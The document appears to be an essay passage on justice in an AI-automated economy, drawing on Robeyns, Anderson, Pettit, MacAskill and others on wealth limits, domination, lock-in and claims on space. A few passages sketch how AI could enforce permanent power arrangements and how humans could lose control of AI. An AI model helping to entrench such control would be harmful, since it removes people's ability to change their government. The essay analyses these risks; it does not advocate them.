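In *Having Too Much*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017) defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more money than they need to flourish fully. She calls anything above that surplus money. If nobody in A needs more than 200 to flourish fully, the owner has a surplus of 4,800, and dividing it among the other 99 people would raise each of them from 45 to about 93.

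One of her arguments is that other people have urgent needs, while surplus money adds nothing to its owner's flourishing. This argument for a limit on wealth holds only while there is extreme poverty, serious disadvantage or an urgent common problem, such as climate change, that public money could help to solve. A rich country with a generous floor might deal with disadvantage at home, but the argument would still apply while people elsewhere lived on $3 a day.

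Robeyns's other argument is about democracy, and it doesn't depend on anyone being poor. Rich people can fund politicians, influence who gets to stand for election, buy newspapers, pay for research that suits them, and threaten to move their companies abroad. Robeyns considers rules on campaign money, and a proposal by Dean Machin to make the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on wealth above a limit and the loss of some political rights. She thinks these would help but not restore political equality, because so much influence passes through friendships, clubs and private meetings.

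Robert Huseby, in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, finds the idea of very limited value to debates about justice. Someone who already accepts political equality and priority for the worse off can indeed object to A without it. Colin Hickey is more sympathetic, and in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* he gives reasons why people who want a floor should also want a ceiling. Even if Huseby is right, the democratic argument is useful in an assessment because it draws attention to the owner's 5,000 even when nobody at 45 lacks anything. But a limit on personal wealth would leave some kinds of power untouched, such as the power that comes with the single voting share Anthropic's founders control.

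### Equality as a relation

Anderson thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to how much each person has. Movements for equality have historically fought hierarchies in which some people could command, exclude or look down on others. She thinks people are equals when they owe each other reasons for what they do and nobody has to act inferior to be heard. Money matters mainly because it can protect or destroy these relations. Once everyone has enough to live as an equal, she finds further income inequality less troubling, as long as rich people can't easily turn money into status or political influence.

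Anderson asks what people need in order to function as human beings, as participants in production and as citizens. The family in the flat does well on the first, with food, housing and medicine. As citizens, they can vote and use public places, though owners may have much more influence. They do worst as participants in production, where Anderson's list includes access to the means of production, a free choice of occupation and recognition for what one contributes. This is why she calls unemployment insurance "a poor substitute for work". A larger payment would not fix this problem, but access to computing power might, if it let the daughter start her business.

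The reason a government gives for the payment also matters. Anderson criticises luck egalitarians, who want to compensate people for bad luck they did not choose, by imagining the letters that might come with the cheques. One tells people with little talent that others don't value what they have to offer, so the productive will share what their superior abilities have made. A government could justify a basic income in much the same way, by telling people that their work is worthless and the owners have agreed to support them. It could instead describe the same $45,000 as a citizen's share of what everyone's knowledge made possible. Unlike the first explanation, this treats the recipient as an equal.

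Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem in a later chapter, which emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) summarises. Automation would remove a common hierarchy of command, because people without jobs would no longer take orders from a boss. That would be a gain in freedom for anyone who had a bad boss. But people without jobs could still lose standing, meaning that their interests would count for less, because nobody would need anything from them.

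### Living at someone else's mercy

The owner in A might voluntarily pay the 99 people enough to meet all their needs, never miss a month, treat them kindly and ask for nothing. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that they are still not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as the absence of domination, where nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please. A slave with a gentle master is still a slave, because the master could change his mind. Anderson similarly warns about societies where property is so unequal that some adults "live at the mercy of others".

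The people in this example can ask for the payment but can't demand it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg illustrated the difference in 1970 with an imaginary place called Nowheresville. Its inhabitants are very kind, but they have no rights, so nobody can complain of being wronged when help doesn't come. He thought people who cannot claim anything as their due lose some of their self-respect, and a larger gift does not change that.

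Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, two critics of Pettit, think freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. If the chance that the owner will stop paying is one in a million, on their view the 99 have lost almost no freedom. They can also explain what is wrong with having to flatter the owner to keep an income, since people in that position are not free to be rude to him and still get paid. Their view differs from Pettit's only if the owner would keep paying whatever anybody said or did. In that case the critics seem right that the 99 can do nearly everything they could do with a guaranteed income. But the 99 still lack standing, since only the owner has a say. Even Frankfurt could take this complaint seriously. According to a review of his book *On Inequality*, he distinguished unequal treatment from disrespectful treatment and thought that people often confuse the two.

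With a legal guarantee, people's income no longer depends on any one person's goodwill. If the law entitles every resident to $45,000 a year, an owner who dislikes someone cannot stop her payment, and she can go to court if the money doesn't arrive. She still depends on the legislature, as a pensioner does today, but Pettit does not count that as domination if citizens control the law on equal terms.

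The weak point is whether the 99 would have such control. If the owners choose the candidates and pay for the campaigns, they can get parliament to repeal the guarantee, and the 99 depend on them as before. A legal formula did not protect Alaska's dividend either. For Pettit, the owners' power to do this is enough to make the 99 dependent, whether or not the owners would want to use it.

A practical test is whether the owners, acting together and within the law, could cut the payment against the wishes of most of the people who receive it. A payment that the owners make as a gift fails this test. A payment required by ordinary law passes only if elections are still fair. A constitutional right to the payment is safer if changing it requires a vote of the whole population and if judges and police do not depend on the owners. Voting shares in people's own names would also give them some control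 over the companies.

The guarantee also has to cover more than money. Suppose a family with a secure income relies on one company's AI for schooling, medical advice and dealing with the authorities. If the company can close their account without giving a reason, the family still depends on its goodwill. Some electricity and water companies are already subject to rules such as a duty to serve everyone and a right of appeal before disconnection. Applying such rules to AI companies would solve much of this problem at little cost to their owners.

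## Judge what it means for the long-term future

The long-term value of the constrained-majority scenario depends heavily on whether it is temporary. If voters can undo an unjust arrangement after forty years, most of the harm falls on the people who lived under it, but if nobody can ever undo it, the harm extends to everyone who lives afterwards.

### What could make it permanent

Rulers and rich families have always tried to keep what they had, but sooner or later they failed because they died, their children disagreed with them, or inventions or foreign armies upset their plans. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could remove most of these obstacles. He borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in at a given moment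 if its long-run form was very uncertain before then and only a few possibilities remain likely afterwards. By this definition, inequality could be locked in even if individual owners lost their money, as long as some small group always held most of the wealth.

AI could enforce property rules long after the people who wrote them have died. Suppose a government controlled by capital owners wants to cap taxes on capital at 1% a year forever. It could train an AI to enforce the cap, put it in charge of automated police and soldiers, and store copies in several places so that no attack could destroy them all. Every few years, the government could run the original version again to check that the current one still has the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The plan works only if someone can check an AI's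 goals, which nobody can do reliably today.

Private trusts could work in a similar way. Trammell and Patel note that families once had an even stronger tool, the fee tail, which stopped heirs from selling the family's land, but that most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. A parliament could likewise abolish a trust, even if its AI trustee could guard the fortune indefinitely.

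Owners who lived for centuries would not need heirs or trusts to keep their wealth in the same hands, and they would have a stronger reason to protect their position because they could enjoy it for longer. But if the majority got the same life-extending medicine, people who remembered a more equal society would also go on voting for centuries. Mind copying could also keep the same people in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies.

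The end of upward mobility would remove another source of change. Industrialists who had made their own money were able to challenge the old landowners, but few outsiders would be rich enough to challenge the owners of AI.

A group doesn't need all of these advantages at once. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. The outcome depends on whether each step is safer than the last. If the chance of losing power is 10% at every step, the group has a 35% chance of keeping power through ten steps, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose it. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each time, the group has an 81% chance of staying in power forever.

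### Early claims in space

Claims on resources in space could outlast any rule on Earth. MacAskill estimates that the sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may be able to keep it indefinitely. Settlement could begin within years or decades of AI taking over research, while most people were still living limited but reasonable lives.

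Much would depend on how the world shared out these resources. Giving them to whoever arrives first would favour the owners, who would have the rockets. Government auctions would also favour the owners, because they would be the richest bidders. If the resources are instead divided equally but people can't easily trade them, many resources will go to people who have no use for them or who waste them, according to *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025).

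Current law does not settle the matter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming territory in space, which Pirate Wires blames for slow exploration. But American law has let companies own what they mine there since 2015, and the treaty's ban only works if countries are willing to enforce it. In a Forethought interview, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so he could have a large say in who gets to space first.

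### What could end it

Governments could seize private fortunes. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts this in a major war, when a state needs privately owned factories and planes. Seizing businesses usually damages an economy today, because people work less hard when the state might take what they build. Machines would work just as hard under a new owner, so governments would have less reason to respect property than they do now. The majority would gain from these seizures only if it still controlled the government.

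Voters could also raise taxes on capital or create a public fund, unless an AI enforced a rule against doing so. The majority's power to disrupt might help win such changes, but a reader who replied to Trammell and Patel's essay warns that this power would also give governments a reason to want fewer free people.

Owners may also fight each other, and Milanović expects some of them to recruit allies among the discontented. But this rivalry spreads power only while the contest is undecided. If one owner defeats the rest, power becomes more concentrated, and if defence becomes so easy that nobody can win, every owner keeps what they have. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Its control may therefore not last forever, but that is too far off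 to help most people.

Gifts could disperse the fortunes more peacefully. People value each extra purchase less as they get richer, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually guide most of an owner's spending. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* finds little sign of this so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. If owners received 90% of all income and gave away 6% of their share, their gifts would be 5.4% of the total, slightly more than the 5% payment in the earlier calculations. But they would keep the capital, so the majority would still depend on them.

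The scenario would also end if people later lost control of AI. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts that competition between states will cause this, because people are the slowest part of any chain of command, so a state that leaves decisions to machines has an advantage in war. The owners would then lose their power too, but that wouldn't help the majority. Scott Alexander, replying to *On Owning Galaxies*, sees a strong possibility that AI stays under control and the present economic order continues, partly because nobody has time to replace that order during the transition.

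Judging by history, a constrained-majority future would probably be temporary, since few regimes have lasted for centuries and nobody has yet built the technology that would make one permanent. But history may be a poor guide if AI removes the pressures that brought those regimes down. Even a short constrained-majority period could have permanent effects if it coincided with the first claims in space or the writing of rules that AI would then enforce.

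### Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe

Humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the term to anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth's intelligent life for a good future. One of his categories is "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation develops all the important technologies but uses them to build a hopelessly flawed world.

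In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also counts dystopias from which there is no recovery as existential catastrophes. A few people might force such a world on everyone else, its inhabitants might want it despite its flaws, or competition might trap them in it even though nobody wants it. Ord suggests measuring the loss by comparing the best future still possible with the best one that was possible before. If the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the earlier one, an existential catastrophe has happened.

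This test gives different answers for different versions of the scenario. The answers in the table assume that most of humanity's potential lies in what it could do beyond Earth.

| Version of the scenario | Potential that remains | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters end it after 40 years | Almost all | No |
| It lasts on Earth, but everyone has a say over space | Probably most | Probably not |
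| A few owners hold space forever and use it very well | Possibly most | No, though it is unfair |
| A few owners hold space forever and waste it | A small fraction | Yes |

The second row could also be a catastrophe on the view that most of what matters is how people live on Earth. A temporary constrained-majority period would not be a catastrophe on either view, but it could be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, because it would give a few people great influence just when the world was making decisions that are hard to reverse.

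### How far it might fall short

Forethought's Better Futures essays argue that even very pleasant futures may achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. They multiply the chance that civilisation survives by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures achieve 10% of the best possible value on average, the product is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, but doubling the average value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%.

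Moorhouse and MacAskill define these fractions with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that future and extinction. They apply this standard to a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, in a world without war or environmental destruction. Even this world might mistreat digital minds or ban the most valuable experiences, and its inhabitants might never notice. It might also be far too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best future's value.

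The constrained-majority scenario falls short of common-sense utopia because most people in it have limited access and little power. If the owners alone could afford to live for centuries, it would also have a flaw that Moorhouse and MacAskill list, with some lives short and limited while others are extraordinarily long and good.

They expect one such flaw to remove much of a future's value, because that value may depend on multiplying its scores on the things that matter rather than averaging them. For example, a world might score 0.9 out of 1 on comfort, health, friendship and personal freedom, but 0.1 on ordinary people's share in decisions. Multiplying the five scores gives about 7% of a perfect result, while averaging them gives 74%. If each score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

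The choice between multiplying and averaging therefore matters more here than any fact about the scenario. Multiplying makes sense in some cases, since freedom is worth little to a person in constant agony. It is harder to believe that lacking political influence removes nine tenths of the value of a long, healthy life among friends.

### Why decent lives may be good enough

A small fraction of an enormous value can still be very large. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren even though it isn't. Our own world with all its pain removed might be worth just as small a fraction.

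The gambles also give people a reason to distrust low scores. If a constrained-majority world is worth 7% of the best future, then an 8% chance of the best future and a 92% chance that everyone dies would be better than keeping that world, though few of its inhabitants would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that preferring such a gamble seems bizarre, but they think the alternatives have worse problems.

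The main alternative view is that value has a ceiling, and that one happy planet gets close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view still make great futures rare. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, a tiny proportion of suffering would ruin a civilisation that filled the universe, because the total suffering would be huge. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a universe with a million galaxies of each would be worth nothing, but one additional happy star system would make it a great future. These problems are serious for judging civilisations of cosmic size, but matter much less for a constrained-majority world that stays near Earth and treats people decently, which could still score well.

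Someone who can't decide between these views might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.01% of the best future on one view and 80% on two others, so the average is about 53%. But they stress that the answer changes completely depending on how one puts the views on a common scale, so this average is weak evidence that decent lives are enough.

A better defence is that a decent world can improve later. People with secure lives and fair elections could take their time deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. The value of their world would then include both the good lives in it and the chance of something much better. This defence fails if AI enforces rules that nobody can amend, or if owners have already claimed the resources that later generations would need. It also requires people to want improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill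 worry that future people could alter their own wishes, and their children's, until a mediocre world satisfied them completely.

### Who should hold distant resources

Who owns distant galaxies is important if it matters what lives or other good things exist there, because the owners will decide what to create. Someone who thinks that only the interests of existing people count could let a few owners have them all, since nobody alive needs a distant galaxy once everyone on Earth has enough.

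Some owners might create wonderful civilisations. Others might want thousands of copies of themselves, or more shrines than a rival has, and never feel they had enough. Wise AI advisers might not change their minds, since Forethought expects many people to ignore moral advice that conflicts with what they already want.

A small group is also less likely to include anyone with the right values. Suppose one person in 1,000 has them, and owners are as likely to have them as anyone else. A group of 100 owners then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would include about ten. Small groups can also avoid their critics, so they are slower to discover mistakes. Having more owners would help less if they all relied on the same AI's advice, because they could all make the same mistake. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a few people inside AI companies decide the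 character of systems to which society is handing more and more decisions.

Trade can sometimes give people with different values nearly everything they want. If one group wants happy communities close to home and another wants as many good lives as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. But people with limited but reasonable lives would have little to trade, so their values would affect the outcome only if some owners shared them. Bargaining also makes extortion possible. An owner who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care gives up resources.

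Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to want resources spread among many owners. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values filling it with copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as filling it with happy civilisations. Nobody values other people's copies, but everyone values happy civilisations wherever they are. If they act separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each owner values the result in each galaxy a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies, but there are a million such galaxies, so each is 1,000 times better off. With only 100 owners, the same deal would give each a tenth of the value they would get from making copies, so they would refuse it.

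Every owner would be tempted to break the agreement while the others kept it, so it would probably need a government that could tax them. The gain also depends on what people want. The agreement would change nothing if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on good causes regardless of how much good the money does, which is one way to describe how people behave today.

These arguments support giving many people a say over distant resources even if ownership on Earth remains very unequal. Governments could refuse to recognise private claims on other star systems until the world had agreed how to share them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing the law on such claims before AI speeds up technological change. Agreement should be easier to reach before that happens, because no country or company would yet know whether it was giving up a winning position.
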